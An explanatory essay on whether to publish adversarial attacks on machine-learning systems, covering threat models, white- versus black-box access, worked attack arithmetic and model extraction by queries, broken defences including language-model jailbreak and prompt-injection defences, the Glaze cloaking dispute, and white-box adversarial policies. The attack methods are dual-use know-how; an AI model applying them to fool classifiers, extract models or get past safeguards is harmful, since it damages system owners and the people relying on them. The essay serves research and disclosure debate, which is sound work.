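# Publishing Adversarial Attacks on Machine-Learning Systems: Misuse, Robustness and the White-Box Question

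## What an attack on a learned system is, and what the attacker must know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make learned systems fail, and how to build systems that withstand these attacks. A learned system is a program, such as a spam filter, face-recognition gate, driver-assistance system or chatbot, that gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the subject to work from 1988 and two 2004 papers on fooling spam filters. It counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

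Many of those papers explain how to cause a failure, and people who want to cause it can read them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what, if anything, they should withhold. Much of the disagreement is about how hard an attack is to carry out, which depends on what the attacker can see of the target.

### How a learned system turns inputs into decisions

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for instance, might take a list of numbers recording how often each of a thousand words occurs in an email, and label the email "spam" or "not spam". The simplest design, the linear classifier, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a fixed offset to get a score. The email goes to the junk folder if the score is above zero and to the inbox if it is below. Training adjusts the weights, using many emails that people have already labelled,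 until the classifier labels most of them correctly. A common variant, logistic regression, also converts the score into a probability, such as a 92% chance that the email is spam.

Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step between layers, and can have billions of weights. But once trained, a network that labels images is a fixed function from numbers to a label.

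A policy is the learned rule by which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a self-driving car, chooses an action from what it observes. For a car, the observation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions or, if the agent chooses partly at random, to a probability for each action. Developers usually train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. A car's mistake changes what its camera records a moment later, so one bad action can lead to another, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one email doesn't affect the next email it receives.

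### Attacks, robustness and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a learned model gives a wrong output. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. With chatbots the input is mostly text, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

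Attackers can alter the inputs of a policy too. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports experiments on agents trained to play Atari games, in which the attacker made limited changes to the game image before it reached the policy. Few attackers outside a laboratory can edit inputs so directly. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that a pedestrian can affect what a self-driving car's camera records only by doing something in the street, not by adding noise to chosen pixels. Similarly, a trader can send orders that show up in a rival program's data feed but cannot rewrite anyone else's orders.

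Researchers have trained attackers that work through behaviour alone. Such an attacker, called an adversarial policy, is an agent trained to act in a shared environment so that a particular target agent fails. An example would be a car trained to drive in whatever way makes one model of self-driving car brake or swerve.

In one of Gleave and colleagues' simulated games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another that tries to block it. The runner had already trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, rewarding it only for winning. The new blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted pose, yet it won 86% of games, against 47% for the ordinary blocker. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. The researchers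 also found that the pose worked through what the runner observed. When they hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the same blocker, despite having less information.

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when someone tries to make it fail. It differs from accuracy. A spam filter can sort last month's mail almost perfectly and still let through a message that a spammer has padded with harmless words.

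A system's robustness depends on who is attacking it, so researchers state a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A plausible threat model for an office that checks identities by camera is a fraudster who wants to pass as somebody else, knows nothing about the software, and can hold anything up to the lens but cannot touch the computer behind it. This fraudster could wear specially printed eyeglass frames, which researchers have used to mislead face recognition, but could not edit the image after the camera has taken it.

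*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence because, without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If the attacker may change anything, he can defeat any classifier by replacing a photograph with one of another person. If the attacker's powers are unspecified, the owner can dismiss every successful attack as not the sort he had in mind. Researchers therefore usually limit the size of the change, so that the altered input remains valid and a person would not notice the difference.

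### Levels of access

In a threat model, the terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target's internals: its weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input) or its gradients (how much the output changes when each input changes slightly). A black-box attack uses only the inputs and outputs that an outsider, such as a customer of an online service, can see.

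Definitions of white-box access vary. NIST defines white-box attackers as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls an attacker who has the model but not the training data "gray-box". *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) counts access as white-box if a user can download a working copy of the model. This looser definition is the relevant one for open weights, which are model parameters that anyone can download. Under it, publishing the weights gives everyone white-box access to the model, even if the training data stays private.

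An attacker with partial access may know the architecture, that is, how the developers arranged the layers, but not the weights. Or the service may return a score or a probability with each answer. NIST classes attacks that use these scores as black-box, since the service shows them to every customer, but it separates them from attacks that use only the final decision. This distinction is worth keeping because a score gives the attacker far more information than a yes or no.

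The attacker with the least access cannot query the target at all and must rely on transfer, the success of an attack built on one model against another. Typically the attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the real target. How often this works is an empirical question, and the answer strongly affects whether white-box research helps defenders or attackers.

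Few real attackers begin with full knowledge of the system. Researchers still mostly test under white-box conditions because full access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains.

### The arithmetic of a simple attack

Suppose a linear classifier looks at small images of 1,000 pixels. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each weight has size 0.5, some positive and some negative. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01. In an ordinary digital image that is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white, too little for a person to notice. The score is

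score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

where the x's are the pixels, the w's the weights and b the offset. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 off the score. That is nothing much, but all thousand changes pull the same way:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

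An attack can lower an image's logistic regression score from +2.5, a probability of 92%, to −2.5, or 8%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the general rule in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a limit of ε on the change to each input, the score can shift by ε × m × n. Because ε does not depend on n, the possible shift grows with the number of inputs. With ten pixels, the same attack would move the score by only 0.05.

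Random changes of the same size do very little. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the worst case. A classifier can therefore pass many tests on randomly noisy images and still fail against this attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images and 99% of the altered ones. The attack used a much larger limit of 0.25 per pixel, but people can still read the digits at that level.

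An attacker who has the weights can read the worst direction directly from their signs, without querying the target.

Someone who sees only scores has to find 1,001 unknowns, the thousand weights and the offset, and each query gives one equation. Tramèr and colleagues show that 1,001 queries, one more than the number of inputs, are necessary and sufficient to recover such a model. An all-black image gives the offset. An image with a single white pixel gives the offset plus that pixel's weight, and the attacker repeats this for each pixel. (If the service reports probabilities, a standard formula converts them back into scores.) Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction in 2016, so all 1,001 queries would have cost about ten cents.

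An attacker who sees only the final decision learns much less from each query, and has to search for inputs on the border where the answer flips, then work out the weights from those. In tests on a range of small linear models, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times the 41 that were enough with scores. If that ratio held for a model with 1,000 input features, the attack would take about 50,000 queries and cost about five dollars. A rougher copy, which agreed with the original on more than 99% of the inputs tested, took 827 queries on average.

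All of these attackers end up with the same, or nearly the same, thousand signs. In this example, access affects how much work the attack takes more than whether it is possible. The extra work can still decide whether an attack succeeds. Needing 50,000 queries is a serious obstacle when a service closes accounts after a hundred strange ones, and an attacker who cannot query at all has to hope that an attack built on another model transfers.

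In a deep network, no single list of signs works for every image, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore take the gradient at one image and treat the network as if it were linear nearby. This gives exactly the most damaging change within the limit for logistic regression, but only an approximation for a deep network, and the approximation may be cruder than they supposed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why the method works. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each.

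Copying a network by querying it also takes more work. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a small network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy almost perfectly, or five per parameter. At that rate, copying a model with billions of parameters is impractical. But an attacker seldom needs the whole model, only one input that works, and NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically find one in under 1,000 queries. The lesson of the linear case therefore holds for deep networks, but less strongly. An attacker with less access has to do more work and is less certain to succeed, but often still does.

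### What a paper can release

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both helpful and harmful ends. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic conferences on computer security, gives the example of program analysis that finds software flaws faster, which both defenders and intruders can use. The gradient method is an even clearer example. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make networks give wrong answers, then used the same formula during training to produce altered images, which they paired with the correct labels. This cut one kind of network's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

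"Publishing an attack" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they hand over. For the classifier with 1,000 pixels, a paper could release:

- the fact of a weakness: imperceptible changes can reverse this classifier's answer;
- the method: move every pixel against the sign of its weight;
- code: a program that does so for any set of weights;
- a ready-made attack: the finished list of a thousand signs for one named classifier.

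For other systems, the ready-made attack might be a set of altered images, a prompt, or a trained adversarial policy. Researchers use the term "artefacts" for all of these, as well as for code and data sets.

Someone who learns only that an attack is possible knows that searching for one is worth the trouble. A published method spares them from devising the attack, and published code spares them from programming it. A ready-made attack also removes the need for access, because a black-box attacker who has never seen the weights or sent a query can use a list that somebody with white-box access worked out. The ready-made attack becomes outdated soonest, since the owner can retrain the classifier and may change the signs, while the method carries over to later classifiers. Which release does more harm therefore depends on whether the concern is the next week or the next ten years.

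Authors make these choices separately. Tramèr and colleagues put the code for their attacks online, having informed the affected services in February 2016, some months before the paper came out. (Telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing after an agreed delay is called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure.) For its 2026 conference USENIX expected authors to share their artefacts at submission, but accepted as a reason for withholding them that attackers might use the methods before defences were in place. The rules for 2027 keep that exception, under the name of ["adversarial risk"]

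, in the wording of USENIX.

### Studying an attack and publishing it

Whether to study an attack and whether to publish it are separate questions, and people often answer one with reasons that apply only to the other. USENIX asked authors for its 2026 conference to explain separately why they had decided to do the research and why they had decided to publish it. In the previous year's guidelines, USENIX warned that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research, and sometimes to do it without publishing it. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one.

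People can easily attack a system without publishing the attack. A company can attack its own spam filter every week and repair what it finds without telling outsiders. An academic who finds a flaw in that filter can tell only the company.

The familiar argument that nobody can defend against an attack they do not understand is a good reason to study attacks. It is a reason to publish them only if some defenders who need the knowledge would not get it any other way, which may be true of some attacks and not others. The opposing argument, that criminals could use the method, counts against releasing it but much less against studying it privately. Its weight against release depends on how likely independent discovery is, meaning that an attacker finds the flaw without help from the publication. Where independent discovery is likely, secrecy delays attackers only briefly, and an owner who has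 not been told about the flaw has no repair in the meantime.

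## The case for publishing: unknown weaknesses are the greater danger

Researchers who publish attacks mostly give the same reason for it. Hiding a weakness doesn't remove it, they argue, and people carry on relying on the system in ignorance. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Weaknesses exist whether or not anyone studies them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, locate the vulnerability in the flawed system, "not the specific attack found".
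2. It is better to learn of a weakness from research than from an incident. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, publish in order "to expose weaknesses before real adversaries exploit them".
3. Defenders cannot fix, or allow for, what they do not know about. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, want to help artists "better decide how to protect their artwork and business".
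4. Secrecy protects badly. "It is not reasonable to assume the defense algorithm can be held secret", in the words of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

The researchers conclude from these premises that they should publish. Nasr and colleagues concede that someone could misuse their attack, but judge that withholding it "would be more dangerous".

The claim that weaknesses exist even when nobody has studied them is hard to dispute. In the thousand-pixel classifier, the weights allowed tiny changes to shift the score by 5 before anyone calculated the effect. The claim about secrecy needs more support, because a system seems harder to attack when no outsider knows how it works.

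### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies were sending far more messages because of the telegraph, and an enemy could capture codebooks in the field. One of the rules, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of it. Only the key, a short piece of information such as a word or number that sets up the cipher for particular messages, has to stay secret.

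The reasoning is that a key is easier to replace than a design. An army that loses a key can choose another the same afternoon. If its security depends on keeping the design of a cipher machine secret and the design leaks, it has to invent a new machine, build it and send it to every unit, and the enemy can read its messages in the meantime. A design is also harder to keep secret than a key, since everyone who builds, repairs or captures a machine can give it away.

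*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* applies the principle to machine learning and sets two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output he expected from the one he got. A model's weights make a poor secret because replacing them means retraining the model, and an attacker can sometimes recover them through queries, as with the linear classifier. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* links the principle to the habit of white-box testing, which spread because researchers released their defences and models openly.

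Hall and colleagues favour openness, but they grant that a designer who builds the best defences available and then keeps them secret gives the attacker extra work. They object to relying on secrecy because doing so breeds false confidence and because, in the security profession's experience, opacity tends to weaken designs over time.

Kerckhoffs, however, was advising designers to build systems that would remain secure if their design became known. He did not say what a researcher should do when a designer has ignored this advice and people already depend on the system. Secrecy may then be the only protection left, however poor. Anyone who cites Kerckhoffs as a reason to publish an attack on such a system needs a further argument.

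### Defences that did not work

The strongest evidence for publishing comes from researchers who attacked other researchers' defences. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a designer can make a classifier look robust by spoiling the gradient, even if the classifier is still just as easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied this effect, which they call obfuscated gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

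Suppose the owner of the thousand-pixel classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score now moves in jumps and is flat between them. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and an attack that follows it goes nowhere. The owner reports a robust classifier. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when he chooses his direction, and move each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight, as before. If the pixel values are evenly spread, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary. Each of those hundred pixels jumps by a full 0.1, so the score falls by

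100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5

which is exactly what it fell by without the defence.

Athalye and colleagues generalised this trick. They ran each input through the whole defence, but when computing the gradient they replaced the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues' method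 of training on altered images. One of them kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The paper therefore also showed later designers that adversarial training was worth building on.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between the model's true worst case and the worst case that the attack finds. For example, the attack in a defence paper might fool a classifier on 10% of images when the best possible attack would fool it on 90%. The obscurity is then 80 percentage points, but readers of the paper see only the 10% figure.

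Athalye and colleagues also published warning signs that designers can look for in their own results. One is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this result means the white-box test was badly done.

Designers did test more carefully afterwards. The share of defence papers that tried an adaptive attack, meaning one built to defeat that particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports these figures. It also examines thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and breaks all of them with existing techniques. Most of the defences added nothing to the robustness of the underlying model.

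The 2020 paper also suggests why researchers had not learned the lesson. Earlier attack papers, it suggests, had shown only the finished attack and not how the attackers arrived at it, so other researchers reused old attacks on new defences without adapting them. The 2020 paper therefore goes through the whole process for each defence, from the initial reading to the final attack. If this explanation is right, other designers learn rather little from being told only that a defence has failed, and even working attack code may not teach them enough.

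Before submitting the paper, the researchers contacted all thirteen teams and offered to share code or altered images so that the teams could check the results. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

Even so, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote both papers, described another failure in May 2024. The defence had passed peer review at one of the top computer security conferences. Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the evaluation code contained a bug, and that changing one line cut the defended model's accuracy to 0%.

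In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in material a model will read. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers proposing these defences had reported success rates near zero. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, in which people got past the defences in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks got past them in none. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were ten years earlier.

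This is very strong evidence of weakness. A working attack proves that a weakness exists, other people can rerun it, and most of the designers whose defenses were broken in the 2020 study agreed that the attacks had succeeded. Athalye and colleagues did not pick easy targets, since they included every paper from one conference that met their criteria. But a few researchers produced much of the evidence. Carlini co-wrote all of these attack papers except *Adversarial Risk*, which another group wrote, and he says most of his work develops attacks. This doesn't cast doubt on the results, but the claim that publishing them was necessary deserves closer scrutiny because of it.

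Most of these defences were also research proposals, and publishing an attack on a prototype that few people use puts few people at risk. The main readers are other designers, who need to know about the weakness. The evidence for publishing is therefore strongest where publishing is least risky, and weaker for attacks on systems that people already rely on.

### The Glaze dispute

Many artists rely on Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago meant to prevent style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Before posting a picture, the artist runs it through Glaze, which adds a "cloak" of small changes that people hardly notice but that make the picture's style register very differently to an image model. A realistic charcoal portrait might register as modern abstract art. The cloak is an adversarial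 example used to protect the artist, and the attacker is whoever tries to get around it.

*Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, reports more than 740,000 downloads by June 2023. It also reports that the tool's makers had told artists it was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it.

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They cloaked pictures by ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and tried four ways of getting round the cloaks. Crowd workers then compared pairs of generated images, one from a model trained on cloaked art and the other from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Workers would prefer the first image almost never if the cloak were perfect, and half the time if it were useless.

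With the most effective method, the workers preferred the imitation made from cloaked art more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had made the cloak. That method used only standard image processing that already existed when the tools came out. Even when the researchers used a common training script and made no attempt to defeat Glaze, the figure was 30%. They calculated from the makers' own tests that it should be at most 10%. The workers were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' limits, but a few confirmed that the imitations of their own style worked.

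The researchers told Glaze's makers about the attack before publishing it in June 2024. The makers thanked them, confirmed that it had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist it. They also objected that the attack often damages the picture, especially faces and textured art, because it replaces much of the detail with a model's predictions. They later added that the researchers' code produced better images than their own reconstruction of it had.

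The makers objected mainly on principle. They took the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and they disagreed. Virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes and are still worth having. They argued that artists suffer harm every day, and that most know protecting their work is a continuing struggle.

Carlini, one of the four attackers, gave his side in an essay, *Why I Attack*. Metacast's podcast notes, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, date the essay to June 2024 and describe it as being about his motives for security research. He made a broader case for openness when he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, partly out of frustration at the friction he had met in publishing his work. Willison's *Career Update* quotes him as saying that the field needs so much progress that no single organisation can work everything out, and so "we need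 to talk about what we're doing".

Hönig and colleagues made a narrower claim than the tool's makers supposed. They wrote that a weak tool may persuade artists that it is safe to post their work, leaving them worse off than if they had no tool and were more cautious. Whether that happens depends on what the artists would have done without the tool.

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the cloak stops a share s of would-be imitators, and a share q of the artists who use it would otherwise have kept their pictures offline. With the cloak, all these artists post, and each faces 1 − s of the ordinary risk. Without it, only 1 − q of them post, and each faces the full risk. There is less imitation with the cloak whenever

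1 − s < 1 − q, that is, whenever s > q

So a cloak that stops 30% of imitators does more good than harm unless more than 30% of its users posted because of it. (This leaves out the income artists earn from being visible online, which favours the cloak, and the damage it does to their pictures, which counts against it.) Glaze's makers in effect assumed that q is small, because artists must show their work to earn a living. Hönig and colleagues worried that s is close to zero. Neither side gave a figure for q in the exchange, so the dispute does not establish that false security is worse than none. A weak cloak leaves artists worse off if they would otherwise not have posted, and better off if they would have posted anyway, provided it stops some imitators.

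Publishing the attack may lower q, because artists who read the warning can keep new work offline, and s, because imitators can read the paper too. For pictures already online, only the second effect applies. Glaze's makers expected artists to update the program and cloak their pictures again, but that does not protect copies already downloaded or stored in an internet archive. Hönig and colleagues make the same point to show that such tools cannot be trusted, but it also means that their warning came too late for every picture artists had already posted.

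Their best reply is that forgers needed no help, because the attack used ordinary tools already available. That is plausible, and the result with the common training script supports it. But they wrote only that forgers "may have already circumvented" the cloaks, which does not show that any had.

Glaze's makers kept its source code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", but this secrecy did not stop Hönig and colleagues. They defeated Glaze without the code, running the released program as a black box.

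### A standard ethics paragraph

The argument now often appears in a few sentences near the end of an attack paper. Nasr and colleagues admit that others could misuse their attack, but argue that silence would be more dangerous because, without public tools for testing, people will deploy defences that only appear to work. That explanation fits their paper, which is about faulty testing.

This argument fits some papers less well. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) presents a jailbreak that worked on five language models. In their ethics section, the researchers acknowledge that releasing "the mechanics of this attack" carries a risk of misuse, but they call publication essential because openness raises awareness and motivates developers to build better safeguards. They do not estimate either effect or say there whether they told the five developers, and they leave defences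 to future work. However, they checked the harmful outputs themselves because sharing them with outside annotators would create dual-use risks. There may be a good reason to keep the outputs from a few annotators while giving the method to everyone, but they do not give one there.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, released full code and data for an attack that makes one family of language models lose information from text they have already processed. They also found patterns inside the models that they suggest could be used to build a defence. The release gives defenders a starting point, although the attack was ready before a defence was.

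A standard paragraph defending publication may be correct, but it does little to show which releases are justified if the same few sentences can be used to defend releasing a testing method, a jailbreak and a full set of attack code.

### From studying an attack to publishing it

Even if all four premises are true, a company can act on them by attacking its own spam filter, without publishing anything. The premises therefore support publication only if some people who need the knowledge will not get it, or will not act on it, unless researchers publish. They support publication in full only if those people also need the method or the code, not just the knowledge that the weakness exists.

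Sometimes the further premise is true. The people most in need of Athalye and colleagues' paper were researchers who had not yet designed their defences, and nobody could have written to them privately because nobody knew who they would be. They also needed the method, since the news that seven defences had failed would not have told them how to test an eighth. (Whether robustness improved as a result is another matter.)

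Publishing an attack also lets outsiders check it. Designers have an interest in disputing an attack on their work, and users cannot judge a claim that comes without details. When other researchers published an earlier attack on Glaze, its makers criticised the method, and Hönig and colleagues designed their study partly to answer that criticism. Private reporting can supply some of this checking, although it does not let uninvolved sceptics repeat the experiment. The 2020 team let the designers of the thirteen defences test the attacks before anyone else saw them, and an independent laboratory could do the same where designers refuse to cooperate.

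Publication also puts pressure on developers, who might otherwise not act on a private report. A private report with a publication deadline keeps most of that pressure. Glaze's makers had the findings before the public did and announced version 2.1 in their reply to the published paper, so it is unclear whether the private notice or the prospect of publicity prompted the update.

Artists who used Glaze also had to be told publicly that its cloaks often failed, because no researcher could have written to everyone who had downloaded it. The makers could have reached many of them, but they had a stake in how the warning sounded. But the artists did not need instructions for removing a cloak. A short notice with sample images, backed by someone independent who had seen the full method, would have let them decide whether to post their next picture.

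Hall and colleagues support openness, but they report that the security community generally prefers staged disclosure to immediate full release. They also say that a good attack paper should offer insight or remedies beyond the attack itself.

The value of private reporting depends on who can act on it. The five models in Khorramrouz and colleagues' study came from five developers, so five messages would have reached everyone who could retrain them. But three of the models have open weights. A developer who repairs such a model cannot repair the copies others have already downloaded, and there is no list of the people who run those copies. These people would need a public warning, even if only the developers received the method.

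## Whether white-box methods help defenders more than attackers

White-box attacks require access to the target model's internals. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) uses this requirement to defend publishing its own attack. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone hostile does.) The paper argues that white-box access "will generally be available to a model's creators but not to its ...", so white-box methods should help people debug a model more than they help people break it.

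If they are right, researchers could judge which attack papers favour defenders by asking what access each attack needs, which would be more useful than a standard ethics paragraph. But the argument works only if access to a system's internals makes an attack much stronger, since otherwise the developer has no real advantage. Developers must also be able to fix the flaws they find, and attackers must not have access to the internals.

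### An attacking agent that sees its opponent's internals

Earlier adversarial policies, such as Gleave and colleagues' blocker, treated the target as part of the environment and learned only from wins and losses. An attacker with white-box access cannot simply follow the gradient, as it could against an image classifier, because the reward depends on how the game unfolds after both agents have moved, and no gradient runs from the reward back to the attacking agent's actions. Casper and colleagues therefore gave the target's internals to the attacking agent as additional observations.

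At each time step both agents observe the state of the game. The target computes its response, and the attacking agent receives some of the numbers from that computation before choosing its own action. These can include:

- the target's action probabilities, meaning how likely it is to make each possible move, which give the attacking agent a glimpse of the near future;
- the target's value estimate, which is its forecast of the reward it will collect from here on;
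- the target's activations, which hold whatever it has registered about the state of play.

The value estimate helps because of how the attacking agent learns. Its training method requires it to build a forecast of its own, so that it can tell whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two forecasts are near mirror images:

V_attacker(s) ≈ −V_target(s)

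where s is the state of the game. If the target expects to win by a goal, the attacking agent should expect to lose by one. So the attacking agent can start from a forecast that the target took millions of steps to learn, with the sign flipped. The match is only rough, because the target learned its forecast against other opponents.

The main experiment used Google Research Football, a video game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. An agent receives a simplified map of both teams, the ball and the active player over the last four time steps, and picks one of 19 actions. It gains one point for scoring a goal, loses one for conceding, and gains 0.1 for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the field. The researchers trained 20 targets for 50 million steps each, half of that against a scripted opponent and half against another trained agent. They then froze the targets and trained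 attacking agents against them for another 50 million steps. A black-box control received only the game observations. The other attackers also received the target's action probabilities and value estimate, its activations, or all of these.

Every kind of white-box attacking agent learned faster than the control and finished stronger. Those that saw the activations did best, performing as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the extra information made no difference, was 0.006 for the agents that saw actions and values, and 0.00002 or less for the others.

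A tenfold saving in steps matters most to someone who has to pay for each one. A developer can play against its own agent all week, while an outsider playing through an online service may hit a usage cap or run up a bill. But needing ten times as many steps doesn't make an attack impossible. Gleave and colleagues' blocker beat its target without any white-box access.

Defenders also benefit because the football attacker needs the target's internal numbers during the match as well as during training. Anyone can use the list of a thousand signs for the linear classifier once somebody else has worked it out, but a person who downloaded the finished football attacker could not use it properly against a closed target, because some of its inputs would be missing. If he also had the target's weights and could see what the target sees, he could get those inputs by running his own copy of the target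 during the match.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

Casper and colleagues also attacked the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, to make it continue ordinary sentence openings with toxic text. The attacking agent altered the model's activations partway through the network rather than writing any words, and an automatic classifier scored the resulting text. Nine agents could see the activations before altering them and nine could not. The agents that could see them were ahead after 90,000 training steps (p = 0.002), but by 150,000 steps the two groups did about equally well.

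This is weaker evidence about access than the football result, partly because the gain was modest and temporary. Both groups also overwrote the model's activations, which no customer of an online service can do. The experiment therefore measured whether reading a model's internals helps someone who can already change them, rather than comparing a developer with an outsider who can only type prompts.

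The usual remedy for adversarial weaknesses is adversarial training, which for a policy means practising against an adversary. The researchers tried this in HalfCheetah, a simulation in which an agent learns to control a running body. Some agents trained alone, some trained against three black-box adversaries that disturbed their movements, and some trained against three white-box adversaries that did the same but also had access to the agent's activations and actions. The researchers trained 50 agents of each kind, kept the best 25, and tested them in 64 versions of the simulator, combining eight levels of friction with eight of mass.

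Agents trained against white-box adversaries coped better than agents trained alone (p = 0.036), but not measurably better than agents trained against black-box adversaries. Casper and colleagues list this lack of advantage over black-box training among their limitations and leave open whether white-box policies can improve robustness.

The test also had no adversary in any of its 64 versions, so it measured how well agents handle unfamiliar physics rather than how well they withstand an opponent, which is what matters for the paper's argument. The paper reports no attempt to retrain the football targets and see whether they still lost. It therefore provides good evidence, at least for one game, that white-box access helps in finding flaws, but no evidence that it helps in fixing them.

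This considerably weakens the claim that defenders have the advantage. An attacker only needs to find a flaw, but a developer must also remove it, and researchers have found Go programs easier to beat than to repair. A developer who cannot remove a flaw can still benefit from knowing about it, by delaying the launch or keeping the agent out of situations where the flaw matters. Image classifiers offer a more encouraging precedent, since Goodfellow and colleagues made a network much harder to fool by using white-box gradients in training. This gives some support to the step from finding flaws to fixing them in classifiers, but that step is still unproven for policies.

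### Auditors start with an attacker's access

Besides developers, the defenders include regulators, customers and academics who want to know whether a system is safe. By default, these outsiders see no more of the system than an attacker does, and a published white-box method is of little use to an auditor who can only send queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should give auditors more access when the public wants a high level of scrutiny.

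Their definition of white-box access includes fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. They add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as source code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Part of their argument is that white-box methods are more efficient. Many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. The attacker either uses thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that could be computed directly from the weights, or attacks another model and hopes the result transfers. White-box methods also find different attacks. Black-box searches on language models often find attacks in ordinary language, whereas gradient methods find strings that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. An auditor without white-box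 access would probably miss that class of failures.

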